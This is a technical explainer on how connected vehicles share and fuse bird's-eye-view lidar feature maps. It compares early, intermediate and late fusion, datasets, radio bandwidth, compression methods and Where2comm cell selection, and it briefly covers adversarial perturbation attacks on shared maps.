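# Sharing and fusing bird's-eye-view feature maps between vehicles: design, security and trade-offs

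## How connected vehicles share what they see

Cooperative perception, which many papers call collaborative perception, is the detection of objects around a vehicle using data from several vehicles or roadside units. The ego vehicle is the one that receives the data, fuses it with its own and acts on the result. Any other vehicle or roadside unit that sends it data is a collaborator. A collaborator could send its raw sensor data or a list of the objects it has detected, but most recent research systems send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes as an intermediate step between sensor data and detections.

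*OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a T-junction where the ego vehicle wants to turn left but roadside vehicles block its view of approaching traffic. Its laser scanner returns no points from the cars behind them, so a better detector on the ego vehicle would not find those cars. Another connected vehicle at the junction can see them, and they appear when the ego vehicle adds that vehicle's scan to its own.

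Distance causes a milder form of the same problem. In *V2V4Real*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted the laser points that fell on surrounding vehicles on real roads in Ohio. With one car scanning, the count dropped steeply with distance, but adding a second car's scan kept it high even at 100 m. Roadside units can help in the same way. In *CoInfra*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) put sensors on light poles around a roundabout in Waterloo, Ontario. They measured "critical-frame completeness", roughly how fully an automated shuttle was aware of the road users that mattered at the critical moments. In the hardest situations, it was 33% to 46% with the shuttle's own sensors and 86% to 100% with the pole sensors added.

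### From laser points to boxes

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives one point in space, and the points from one full turn of the scanner form a point cloud. The lidars in V2V4Real reach 200 m and measure 1.2 million points per second at ten turns per second, or about 120,000 points per turn. The number of points per object varies widely. In the roundabout data of Ning and colleagues, a bus may get over a thousand points, while a pedestrian often gets fewer than ten.

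A detector has to turn this cloud into boxes around objects. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of PointPillars, a common detector in this field. The network divides the ground into squares 0.4 m on a side and groups the points above each square into a vertical pillar. It condenses each pillar into a short list of numbers and puts the list back in the pillar's square, which produces something like an image of the scene from above. Further layers combine neighbouring squares into a coarser grid, the bird's-eye-view (BEV) feature map. Here the map has 176 by 48 cells, each covering roughly 1.6 m by 1.6 m and holding 256 numbers, for a total of about 2.2 million numbers. Training determines what the numbers represent, and a person could not tell a car from a hedge by looking at them.

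The last part of the network, the detection head, processes the map cell by cell. For each candidate box, it outputs a confidence score and seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for heading. Non-maximum suppression then deletes boxes that overlap higher-scoring ones.

The overhead view suits cooperation because it gives all vehicles the same frame of reference. Two vehicles may see opposite sides of a van, but the van stands on one patch of road, so a rotation and a shift align the two maps. *SimBEV2X* (Mehr, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) attributes the BEV format's simpler fusion to this shared frame. The receiver needs to know where the sender was and when. A typical feature message therefore contains the feature map, the sender's pose (its position and orientation) and the time of capture, according to *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online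 Generation for Cooperative Perception* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

The three kinds of fusion differ in where they cut this chain:

- **Early fusion** cuts before the network. Collaborators send raw point clouds, and the ego vehicle merges them with its own and runs the whole detector on the result.
- **Intermediate fusion** cuts at the feature map. Each collaborator runs the first part of the network and sends its map. The ego vehicle aligns the maps, fuses them into one and runs the detection head on that.
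- **Late fusion** cuts after the detection head. Collaborators send finished boxes with confidence scores, and the ego vehicle merges the lists and removes duplicates.

Intermediate fusion computes Y = D(F(f₀, f₁, …, fₙ)), where f₀ is the ego vehicle's own map, f₁ to fₙ are the aligned maps from n collaborators, F is the fusion step, D is the detection head and Y is the list of boxes. Sharing data from a later stage of processing makes the message smaller but preserves less of the original evidence.

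Vehicles have to share data fast enough to keep pace with their sensors. Lidars on real vehicles in these datasets turn ten times per second, and the simulated sensors in OPV2V stream at 20 Hz and record at 10 Hz, so new data arrive every 50 to 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 m in 100 milliseconds. The messages travel by vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, which covers links between vehicles (V2V) and between vehicles and roadside infrastructure (V2I). For OPV2V, Xu and colleagues assumed a channel of 27 megabits per second and ignored senders more than 70 m away. At ten cycles per second, that channel carries about 340 kilobytes per cycle. Delay, clock synchronisation and packet reliability also help determine whether shared data are still usable on arrival, according to the survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

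### Scoring the detections

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one. It is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover (or volume, for 3D boxes). Seen from above, a car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 8 m². If the detector draws a box of the right size but 1 m too far forward, the two boxes share 3 × 2 = 6 m² and together cover 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 m², so the IoU is 0.6. That box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but wrong at 0.7. If the box is also half a metre too far to one side, the IoU falls to 4.5 / 11.5, or 0.39, which is below both thresholds.

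Average precision (AP) scores a whole set of detections. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. The evaluator sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and records the precision at each correct box. AP is the average of these values over all true objects, with zero for each object the detector misses. For example, if there are four true cars and the four predicted boxes are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong and right, the precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses one car, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. AP@0.5 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and AP@0.7 uses a stricter threshold of 0.7. Some papers multiply AP by 100. mAP is the mean AP over several object classes.

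The OPV2V benchmark includes every vehicle hit by at least one laser point from any connected vehicle, so an ego vehicle working alone is penalised for missing cars it could not have seen. With PointPillars, the ego vehicle's AP@0.5 was 0.68 alone and between 0.86 and 0.91 with collaborators, depending on what they sent. AP also weighs all objects equally, so missing a car that is about to cross the ego vehicle's path lowers the score as much as missing a parked one 100 m away. Ning and colleagues object to the field's reliance on AP for this sort of reason, and their completeness measure is meant to reflect safety more closely.

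### False data in a feature map

A collaborator may also send false data on purpose. This malicious sender holds valid credentials, so the radio system accepts its messages as genuine. In the usual attack, the sender computes an honest feature map f from its own sensors and adds a perturbation δ, a second grid of numbers, so that the ego vehicle receives f + δ. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, write the usual restriction as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the size of the change must not exceed a stated limit ε, because a large change would be easy to spot. In one common version, no single number in the map may change by more than ε.

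Random noise of that size often does little harm. An adversarial perturbation is different because the attacker searches for the combination of small changes that pushes the detector furthest towards a wrong answer. The detector may then report an object that does not exist (spoofing), miss a real one (removal) or put a box in the wrong place.

How well an attacker can calculate a perturbation depends on its access to the victim's model. In a white-box attack, it has the whole model, including the network's structure, its parameters, and hence the gradients, which show how a slight change in each input number affects the output. In a black-box attack, it has none of this, though some attackers can still submit trial inputs and observe the response. Under the harder "zero-query" condition that Lin and colleagues define, the attacker gets no response either, so it has to develop its perturbation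 on substitute models and hope that it also works on the victim's.

Intermediate fusion makes it partly realistic to assume that an attacker has white-box access. Mehr and colleagues point out that this kind of fusion assumes all participants use the same network to extract features. A participant that turns malicious would therefore already have the first half of the victim's model.

An ego vehicle can check an incoming map against its own where both vehicles have a good view. At the T-junction, it can't do this for the road behind the parked row, where it needs help, because it can't see that stretch itself. Lin and colleagues call this a verification asymmetry, meaning that the receiver is least able to verify the most valuable messages.

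### The test sets, and what simulation leaves out

Researchers rarely test these systems in live traffic. They replay recordings, and a few public datasets account for much of the work.

| Dataset | Kind | Who shares data | Scenarios | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPV2V | Simulated | 2 to 7 vehicles | 73 | 11,464 frames, 232,913 boxes |
| V2XSet | Simulated, with added errors | 2 to 7 vehicles and roadside units | 55 | 11,447 frames |
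| V2V4Real | Real roads | 2 vehicles | 67 | 20,000 lidar frames, 240,000 boxes |
| V2X-Real | Real streets | 2 vehicles, 2 roadside units | 68 | 33,000 lidar frames, 1.2 million boxes |

The dataset sizes are not quite comparable, because the two simulated sets count frames and the real sets count individual scans. A frame is a moment in time and includes the scans of all the vehicles present. V2V4Real's 20,000 scans, for example, come from about 10,000 moments.

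OPV2V contains clips from the driving simulator CARLA that average 16 seconds. Most are set in CARLA's stock towns, and four are set in a digital copy of Culver City, Los Angeles. V2XSet, which Xu and colleagues built to test V2X-ViT, adds roadside units and a noisy test setting with random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, heading errors of 0.2°, and a delay of 100 milliseconds. For V2V4Real, a Tesla and a Ford drove 410 km, mostly on highways, within 150 m of each other. *V2X-Real* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers dense urban traffic, largely at one equipped intersection, with many pedestrians and an average of 36 objects per scene.

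Simulation provides data easily and with exact labels, but Ning and colleagues note that it does not fully capture real sensor noise, calibration drift, variable communication or the complications of deployment. Their own measurements over a commercial 5G network show variation that a single fixed delay would miss. Messages of 1 to 2 kilobytes took 24 milliseconds on average. Pairs of compressed images, at 500 to 600 kilobytes, took 2.2 seconds, and the network lost 64% of them.

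Models trained on simulated data lose accuracy on real data. In the V2V4Real study, Xu and colleagues trained five intermediate-fusion models only on the simulated OPV2V dataset and tested them on the real Ohio recordings. The models' AP@0.5 was between 22.5 and 32.6 out of 100, which was 34 to 42 points lower than when the same models were trained on real data. A single-vehicle model trained on real data scored 39.8. Adapting the simulation-trained models to the real data helped, but the best of them reached only 40.2.

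In *SV2V-RSim*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with V2X-Real and two fusion methods, Where2comm and CoBEVT. Trained on real data, these scored 51.1 and 53.6 for cars at the 0.5 threshold; trained on OPV2V, they scored 8.6 and 23.4. A more realistic simulator raised the scores to 27.2 and 34.3, so better graphics and geometry close some of the gap, but much of it remains. The simulator's realism may not explain the whole gap, because the lidars also differ. OPV2V simulates a 64-channel lidar, while the cars in V2V4Real carried 32-channel lidars and those in V2X-Real carried 128-channel ones, and a change of sensor could reduce a detector's accuracy on its own. Accuracy and attack results from OPV2V apply to simulated sensors and models trained on them, and the absolute numbers should not be expected to hold on a road.

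By contrast, the real datasets are limited by having few participants. V2V4Real gives the ego vehicle only one collaborator, so if that collaborator is malicious, the ego vehicle has no honest third party to compare it with. Studies of several simultaneous attackers, such as the four-attacker tests of He and colleagues, therefore tend to use simulation. Newer datasets widen the choice somewhat. *Mixed Signals* (2025) offers real recordings from three vehicles and a roadside unit, but the datasets with the most participants are still synthetic. SimBEV2X has up to eight vehicles and four roadside units over 102,200 frames, and SV2V-RSim averages 16 participants per scenario.

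## Choosing what to send: sensor data, feature maps or detections

The choice between sending raw points, feature maps or boxes largely determines how much radio capacity a system needs and which vehicles can take part. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, call intermediate fusion "the dominant paradigm" for the usual reason that it balances communication load against accuracy. The accuracy claim has fairly good support, but the bandwidth claim depends on heavy compression. The messages that standards bodies have defined for real vehicles contain detected objects.

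### How research moved to feature maps

Researchers first tried sharing detections and raw sensor data. In 2012, Andreas Rauch and colleagues merged lists of objects that different cars had detected. In 2019, a group at the University of North Texas merged raw point clouds in a system called Cooper. Later that year, the same group's *F-Cooper* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2019) merged feature maps, which are computed from the sensor data and used to produce detections. The researchers argued that if two cars each see half of an object and neither recognises it, merging their detections will not recover it. Merging raw points could, but they put a typical lidar frame at about 4 MB, too much for existing wireless networks. They also expected feature maps to protect privacy better than raw data, but did not test this.

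F-Cooper has two versions. One divides space into small blocks (voxels) and sends 128 numbers for each block that contains a laser point. The other runs more of the network first and sends a whole BEV feature map. In both, the ego vehicle aligns the two grids and, where they overlap, keeps the larger of each pair of values. Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on recordings from two cars with 16-beam lidars. At road intersections, precision for cars more than 20 m away was 20% with one car's data, 72% with either shared voxel features or shared raw points, and 53% with shared BEV maps. In one crowded parking lot, the same measure was 19% with one car's data, 50% with raw points, 46% with voxel features and 25% with BEV maps. The BEV map was therefore the least accurate of the three shared formats in these early, small tests, though it had the advantage of compressing well.

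*V2VNet* (Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument for sending feature maps. Raw sensor data preserve everything, but they need a lot of bandwidth, and the ego vehicle has to process every other car's points along with its own. Bounding boxes need almost no bandwidth, but they leave out context and uncertainty that would help the receiver merge them. With feature maps, each sender has already done much of the computation, and a neural network can learn to compress the result.

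The V2VNet experiment used simulated traffic with up to seven connected vehicles. AP@0.7, out of 100, was 68.5 for a car alone, 86.3 with shared boxes, 88.5 with shared lidar data and 89.9 with shared features. Feature sharing was also less affected by messages that arrived up to 100 milliseconds late. However, V2VNet, the feature-sharing system, had a trained component to correct for delay, while the box-sharing system had only a simple velocity model and the lidar-sharing system had no correction.

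### Accuracy at the three levels

OPV2V allowed a more systematic comparison. Xu and colleagues took four lidar detectors and ran each one alone and at all three levels of sharing. These are the AP@0.7 scores on test scenes from the simulator's stock towns:

| Detector | Alone | Late (boxes) | Early (raw points) | Intermediate (features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 0.406 | 0.578 | 0.678 | 0.687 |
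| PointPillars | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| SECOND | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.813 | 0.826 |
| VoxelNet | 0.526 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.864 |

Sharing feature maps gave the best results with all four detectors. In the digital copy of Culver City, it gave the best results with three, and sharing raw points did slightly better with the fourth, PIXOR.

Features beat raw points in the table, even though a network computes the features from those points and can't add information to them. Xu and colleagues credit their attention module, which learns how much weight to give each vehicle's features in each cell. The early-fusion system pools the points without such a module. The table therefore compares a more elaborate fusion method with two basic ones, and some of the lead probably comes from the method rather than the kind of message.

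Sharing boxes ranked last among the sharing methods, but it still gave most of the accuracy gain that sharing features did. With PointPillars, sharing boxes raised AP@0.7 by 0.179, which is 84% of the 0.213 gain from sharing features. With the other detectors, it gave between 61% and 77% of the gain.

Standard late fusion has done worse on real roads. *Misbehavior Detection in Uncertainty Aware Object Level Cooperative Perception for Motion Planning* (Redmill and Srinivasan, 2025) compares published results for V2V4Real with those of its own improved late-fusion method. In the delayed test, the other car's data were one scan old. Each entry gives AP@0.5, then AP@0.7, out of 100.

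| Method | No delay | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's detector, one car | 39.8 / 22.0 | 39.8 / 22.0 |
| Standard late fusion | 55.0 / 26.7 | 50.2 / 22.4 |
| Early fusion | 59.7 / 32.1 | 52.1 / 25.8 |
| Five intermediate-fusion methods | 60.7–66.5 / 31.8–36.9 | 53.6–58.6 / 26.7–29.7 |
| Redmill and Srinivasan's detector, one car | 48.2 / 32.2 | 48.2 / 32.2 |
| Redmill and Srinivasan's late fusion | 70.2 / 39.7 | 63.3 / 33.9 |

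In the published results, standard late fusion added only 4.7 points to the single car's AP@0.7, while the best intermediate method added 14.9. Standard late fusion uses non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box even if a deleted one was more accurately placed. Redmill and Srinivasan's improved version of late fusion, which beat all of these methods, has each car send an uncertainty estimate for every number in a box. The ego vehicle averages the overlapping boxes, giving more weight to the more certain numbers, and then drops any box that remains too uncertain. It takes the heading from the most confident box instead of averaging, because lidar detectors often confuse the front and back of a car, and averaging two opposite headings could turn the box sideways.

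The improved method also started from a stronger detector, so this doesn't establish that boxes are better than features. It gained 22.0 points at AP@0.5 and 7.5 at AP@0.7 over its own single-car score, while the best intermediate methods gained 26.7 and 14.9 over theirs. A feature-sharing system built on the stronger detector might well outperform it, but the comparison doesn't include one. The comparison does show that the late-fusion baseline in many papers is weak, so a designer who rejects boxes because of that baseline may be ruling them out too early.

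Between 50 and 100 m, the improved late fusion raised AP@0.7 from 4.6 to 34.3, well above any of the published methods. Within 30 m, it lowered the score from 51.7 to 46.6, because the ego vehicle already had a good view of those cars and averaging in another vehicle's estimate moved some boxes away from the correct position. V2X-ViT, which shares features, improved its score within 30 m from 42.6 to 55.3.

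Other recent real-world evidence favours sending feature maps. In *V2U4Real* (2026), a dataset that pairs a car with a drone, intermediate fusion did significantly better than both early and late fusion. Its remaining errors came mostly from inaccurate positions and the very different views a car and a drone have of the same object.

### How large the messages are

Whether feature maps take less bandwidth to send than raw data depends on the map. Many papers nevertheless present them as a way to save bandwidth. Mehr and colleagues, for example, write that intermediate fusion can address the bandwidth problem of early fusion.

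The BEV map in F-Cooper has 400 by 352 cells, or 140,800, and 128 numbers per cell. At 4 bytes per number, that makes 72.1 MB, which is the size Chen and colleagues report. A map with the same grid and half as many numbers per cell (64 channels, in the field's terms) has a size of

140,800 × 64 × 4 bytes ≈ 36 MB.

Sending it ten times per second would take about 2.9 gigabits per second.

The uncompressed feature map is 17 times as large as the sensor data it came from. The 64-beam lidar in OPV2V measures 1.3 million points per second, or 130,000 per turn at ten turns per second. If each point takes 16 bytes, for three coordinates and a brightness value, one turn takes about 2.1 MB. A list of 50 boxes, with seven numbers and a confidence score for each, takes 1.6 KB before headers and signatures, or 3 KB with an uncertainty for each of the seven numbers.

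The best recent evidence on radio capacity comes from *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026). The team equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X radios, which use cellular technology to send data directly between vehicles. The message sizes and delivery times they report for a single sender imply a rate of 1.2 to 2.1 megabits per second, or 15 to 26 KB per frame at 10 Hz.

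| Message from one sender | Size per frame | Rate at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map, 140,800 cells × 64 channels | 36 MB | 2,900 Mbit/s |
| V2X-ViT's feature map, 8,448 cells × 256 channels | 8.7 MB | 690 Mbit/s |
| Raw 64-beam lidar frame | 2.1 MB | 170 Mbit/s |
| 36 MB feature map after 417-fold compression | 86 KB | 6.9 Mbit/s |
| Raw lidar frame after 33-fold compression | 63 KB | 5.0 Mbit/s |
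| 36 MB feature map after 4,096-fold compression | 8.8 KB | 0.7 Mbit/s |
| 50 boxes | 1.6 KB | 0.13 Mbit/s |
| *Measured C-V2X capacity* | *15–26 KB* | *1.2–2.1 Mbit/s* |

The compression factors in the table come from two of the early studies. V2VNet compressed features 417-fold with little loss of accuracy, compared with 33-fold for Draco, a standard lidar compressor, and concluded that features are much easier to compress. However, the radio capacity needed depends on the final size, and a feature map starts out larger. After compression at those ratios, the 36 MB map would still be larger than the lidar frame, while V2X-ViT's coarser map would be smaller, at about 21 KB. OPV2V compressed features up to 4,096-fold and lost only about three points of AP. If that ratio carried over to other maps and to real data, sharing features would need far less capacity than sharing raw lidar. All three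 ratios come from simulated data, so the compressed rows are rough guides.

Some published savings also come from comparing compressed feature maps with uncompressed sensor data. Chen and colleagues reduced their 72.1 MB map to less than 1 MB by exploiting its many zeros, and to about 250 KB on average by sending only 45 of its 128 channels. They compared this with roughly 2 MB of uncompressed raw points. Draco's 33-fold compression would reduce those points to about 60 KB.

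Finer grids increase the size again. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive Fusion of LiDAR Features for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, vehicles share a detailed early grid and a coarser later one. Shrinking the early grid's cells from 0.4 m to 0.12 m on a side improved detection but multiplied the number of cells by 11.

The units of message size also need checking, because papers commonly give the base-2 logarithm of the number of bytes, as *WaveComm* (2026) does. On that scale, the 36 MB map is 25.1 and the raw lidar frame is 21.0, which makes a 17-fold difference look small.

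### What a real radio does to accuracy

The early studies assumed much higher data rates than those measured in 2026. V2VNet assumed 25 megabits per second and calculated a delay of 9 milliseconds. OPV2V assumed a similar rate and calculated a delay of about 5 milliseconds. Those delays imply compressed messages of about 28 KB and 17 KB. At the measured rates, the larger message would take 110 to 190 milliseconds and the smaller one 65 to 110. One sender would therefore take up most of a 100-millisecond cycle or exceed it.

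The measured rates come from one project and one generation of radio, so they are not a fixed limit. But the rates in the 5G measurements by Ning and colleagues were also low, with image pairs arriving at only about 2 megabits per second.

Wu and colleagues retrained six feature-sharing models on their CooperScene recordings and tested them with unlimited communication capacity and then under the C-V2X limit. With three collaborators and no limit, all six scored between 0.73 and 0.81 mAP@0.5. A single car scored between 0.18 and 0.24, depending on the car and the detector.

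V2VNet's score fell the most under the limit, from 0.75 to 0.23 with three collaborators, which is no better than a car alone. In this version it shared 10 MB per collaborator, and a single message took more than a minute to arrive. It did better with fewer partners, scoring 0.33 when only the roadside unit was sending. Four models with messages of 0.34 to 0.5 MB fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. CoSDH, which sends about 60 KB per collaborator, scored lowest of the six models without the limit (0.73) but highest with it (0.61). Its messages still took about 0.3 seconds to arrive with one sender and 0.9 seconds with three.

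A ranking that leaves out the radio link can therefore put the wrong system first. Late fusion would certainly have delivered its boxes sooner, but the benchmark has no model that shares only boxes, so it doesn't show whether a well-built one would have beaten CoSDH under the same limit.

Small messages can still be lost or delayed. In a further test, Wu and colleagues had each car send only the laser points that fell on labelled objects, thinned out to fit the channel. This needed only 1.25 megabits per second, but the radios lost 38% of the packets, the average delay was 31 milliseconds, and accuracy still dropped. The test used human-checked labels to choose the points, so no vehicle could do quite the same on the road.

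In *Fleets Need a Context Plane* (2026), full feature sharing across a fleet of drones takes 13.1 MB per frame, far more than their wireless links can carry.

### The case for sending boxes

Feature maps pose a compatibility problem as well as a bandwidth one. Any receiver can interpret a detection box, which gives an object's size, position and heading, but only a network that has learned the same encoding can interpret a feature map. Mehr and colleagues warn that accuracy drops sharply when participants use different feature extractors, and that this can make intermediate fusion impractical for mixed fleets. Adapters can translate between encoders, but training one for each sender-receiver pair would require 90 adapters for ten different encoders. A software update that retrains an encoder could also stop its adapters from working.

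Redmill and Srinivasan point out that making perception networks compatible could also force manufacturers to disclose proprietary details. They chose to send boxes partly for that reason, since late fusion works with any detector.

Boxes are also easier to check. An engineer can plot a received box on a map and compare it with camera footage to see whether a car was there. Software can test whether the object moves plausibly or sits in space that another vehicle has detected as empty. The numbers in a feature map can't be interpreted this directly, which makes both faults and attacks harder to find.

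In an older experiment on OPV2V data, *Cooperative Perception With Learning-Based V2V Communications*, Liu, Chen and colleagues added noise and signal fading to the transmitted numbers. With only these effects, feature sharing was the most robust method, with AP@0.7 above 76% at every noise level tested. When they also modelled the weakening of the signal with distance, its AP@0.7 fell from above 80% to about 10% as conditions got worse. Early and late fusion recovered in the worst conditions because the distorted points and boxes landed outside the detection area, so the ego vehicle discarded them and relied on its own sensors. Badly damaged features stayed in the grid and spoiled the result. Packet radios behave differently, since a packet usually arrives intact or not at all, but the experiment shows that it helps if the receiver can recognise wrong data.

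The main weakness of boxes, which Chen and colleagues identified in 2019, is that an object has no box if no vehicle detects it. Boxes also give the ego vehicle little information for resolving a disagreement between two senders. *VeriFuse* (2026) makes this point about the fixed geometric rules in late fusion, which can merge or delete conflicting boxes but can't determine why they conflict.

### What standard messages carry

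Standards bodies have chosen to have vehicles share detected objects. The European body ETSI specifies a Collective Perception Service, in which vehicles and roadside units broadcast what they have detected. Redmill and Srinivasan describe its message as having one container for perceived objects and another for the area the sender sees as free. The service supplements older safety messages, in which a vehicle reports its own state, such as position and speed. The American standard SAE J3224 defines a Sensor Data Sharing Message that also describes detected objects.

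Neither format provides for learned feature maps, so two manufacturers that wanted to exchange them would have to agree between themselves on the encoder, grid, compression method and how to handle updates. Recent work still treats this as an open problem. *VeriFuse* notes that feature-sharing methods depend on a shared or adapted protocol, and keeps lists of boxes as its basic format to avoid this.

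CooperScene is closer to live use than most tests of feature sharing, because Wu and colleagues sent data of the required sizes over working radios. They calculated the effect on detection afterwards, using recorded scenes and a network simulator, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a car would drive using the shared data.

### When each choice wins

For vehicles from different manufacturers, bounding boxes are the best starting point because they fit the standard messages and leave spare capacity on a radio link of one or two megabits per second. A designer should send uncertainties with the boxes and use a better merging rule than keeping the most confident box, since the V2V4Real results suggest that these low-overhead changes help. Close to the ego vehicle, where its own view is good, using its own box may be better than averaging it with another vehicle's.

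Feature maps make most sense when one organisation controls both ends, as with a single manufacturer's fleet or a shuttle operator that owns its roadside units, because that organisation can install the same encoder everywhere and update all copies together. The scenes should also justify the extra effort, for instance because vehicles often see only parts of the objects that matter. And the compressed messages have to fit the channel when all senders are active. In the CooperScene measurements, three senders together achieved between 0.8 and 2.2 megabits per second, which leaves each roughly 3 to 9 KB per frame at 10 Hz. Of the feature messages in the size table, only the one with 4,096-fold compression falls within that range, at the top end.

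Sending raw data suits places with plenty of network capacity, such as a junction where several lidars are wired to the same computer. The operator does not depend on a shared encoder and can replace the detector without changing what the sensors send. However, fusing raw data (early fusion) requires compatible sensors, as *VeriFuse* points out, and a computer fast enough to process all the points together. There is little reason to use early fusion over a shared radio channel, since sharing features scored higher on both OPV2V and V2V4Real.

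A system can also combine levels. In *VeriFuse*, vehicles exchange boxes by default and request limited further evidence about a region only when the boxes conflict. CoSDH combines boxes with features from regions where the sender can supply what the receiver lacks. A mixed fleet could similarly share boxes among all vehicles and features between those with the same encoder. Wang and colleagues simulated a version of this in which each sender had an equal chance of transmitting raw data, features or boxes. The mix achieved an AP@0.7 of 88.6, compared with 86.3 for boxes alone and 89.9 for features alone.

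## Building, shrinking, aligning and fusing the feature maps

A feature-sharing system runs the same chain of steps on every frame. He and colleagues write the chain in much the following form, to which the table adds the compression steps:

| Step | Formula | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | gᵢ = E(xᵢ) | Vehicle i turns its sensor data xᵢ into a feature map gᵢ |
| Shrink | mᵢ = S(gᵢ) | Each collaborator compresses its map into a message mᵢ |
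| Rebuild | ĝᵢ = S′(mᵢ) | The ego vehicle expands the message into an approximate map ĝᵢ |
| Align | fᵢ = W(ĝᵢ, Tᵢ) | It moves that map into its own coordinates, where Tᵢ is the rotation and shift between the two poses |
| Fuse | h = F(f₀, f₁, …, fₙ) | It combines the aligned maps with its own, f₀ |
| Detect | Y = D(h) | The detection head turns the fused map into boxes |

Developers usually train the learned parts together. Training uses errors in the final boxes to adjust fusion, alignment, compression and the encoder, so each part adapts to the others. This helps explain how very small messages can work, and it also explains why a map from a separately trained network won't be compatible. The encoder and the detection head are much the same as in a single car, so most of the design work is in the steps between them.

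### Fewer numbers, fewer bits

The feature map in V2X-ViT has 8,448 cells with 256 four-byte numbers each, or 1,024 bytes per cell. A vehicle can send less data by using fewer numbers per cell, fewer bits per number or fewer cells.

Channel compression reduces how many numbers each cell holds. The sender multiplies each cell's 256 numbers by a learned matrix that outputs, say, 8, a 32-to-1 reduction, and the ego vehicle multiplies those 8 by another learned matrix to get 256 back. Each multiplication is a 1×1 convolution, because it applies the same matrix to every cell and doesn't mix neighbouring cells. Xu and colleagues use a series of 1×1 convolutions in V2X-ViT. The encoder in their earlier OPV2V system also pools neighbouring cells, which lowers the grid's resolution as well as the number of channels.

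Quantisation reduces the bits. Storing each number in one byte instead of four makes the message four times smaller. A codebook goes much further by replacing all of a cell's numbers with a single index. Sender and receiver hold the same list of K learned vectors e₁ to e_K, and the sender transmits the position of the one nearest to its own vector g:

k = the value that minimises ‖g − eₖ‖².

With K = 64, the index takes 6 bits. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so during training the system passes the gradient from the later layers straight through this step, as if no rounding had happened. Entropy coding can shorten the list of indices without further loss by giving common indices shorter codes.

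These are the resulting sizes for the V2X-ViT map, by simple arithmetic:

| What the sender transmits | Bytes per cell sent | Whole message |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,024 | 8.7 MB |
| 8 of 256 channels (32 to 1) | 32 | 270 KB |
| The same, in one-byte numbers | 8 | 68 KB |
| One index from a 64-entry codebook | 0.75 | 6.3 KB |
| 64 selected cells, uncompressed, with coordinates | 1,028 | 66 KB |

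Compressing feature maps with a codebook mainly makes the detector place its boxes less precisely. Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026), in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*, measured this effect on DAIR-V2X, a set of real recordings from a vehicle and a roadside unit at intersections in China. Their reference model, CoBEVT, scored 0.72 at AP@0.5 and 0.58 at AP@0.7 with uncompressed messages of 6.3 MB. A 64-entry codebook cut the message to 4.6 KB and the scores to 0.71 and 0.52. Also halving the grid resolution in both directions lowered the scores to 0.65 and 0.39. In the OPV2V experiments, 4,096-fold compression lowered the score by only about three points. Those experiments used simulated data and a different compressor, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a designer should not count on the smaller loss.

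*WaveComm* works on spatial frequency, much as JPEG does for photographs. It separates the map's broad pattern from its edges and fine texture, on the assumption that the fine detail adds little to detection for the bandwidth it uses. The receiver then rebuilds a full map.

All of these methods compress the sender's map as if the receiver knew nothing. In practice the ego vehicle has its own map of much the same scene. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-DSC*, use a result from information theory, the Slepian–Wolf theorem, which concerns two related sources X and Y. If the receiver already holds Y, the sender can in principle describe X losslessly with

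H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

bits on average, where H(X) is the information in X and I(X;Y) is the part it shares with Y. Surprisingly, the sender doesn't need to see Y to achieve this. Feature maps are too complicated for the classical codes, so Zeng and colleagues train a decoder that takes both the message and the ego vehicle's own map as input. On DAIR-V2X their system scored 0.758 at AP@0.5 with 10 KB per message, compared with 0.746 at 28 KB for CodeFilling, an earlier codebook method.

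The theoretical saving is largest where the two views overlap, which is where the ego vehicle needs the least help. Behind a parked truck, the ego vehicle's own map contains little information about what the sender sees, so the sender has to supply nearly all of it. The rebuilt map also contains some of what the ego vehicle already predicted, so its agreement with the ego vehicle's own map is weaker confirmation than it seems.

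### Choosing cells with Where2comm

Most of a BEV map covers empty road, buildings and verges, so *Where2comm* (2022) introduced a method in which a sender transmits only the cells likely to matter for detection. Many later systems copy or modify this method.

Each vehicle computes a **confidence map** by running a detection-style network over its own feature map. The network gives each cell a value C between 0 and 1, and a high value means the cell probably contains part of an object.

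The receiver computes a **request map**, R = 1 − C, from its own confidence map C and sends it to the other vehicles. High values mark places where the receiver has found nothing, either because nothing is there or because it can't see.

**Selection.** The sender multiplies its confidence by the receiver's request in every cell and keeps the top-scoring cells that fit the budget. The mask for a message from i to j is M = select(Cᵢ ⊙ Rⱼ), where C is confidence, R is the request and ⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication. In the first round the sender has no request yet, so it ranks cells by confidence alone.

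The sparse message is Z = M ⊙ fᵢ. The sender transmits only the feature vectors and coordinates of the chosen cells, because all other cells are zero.

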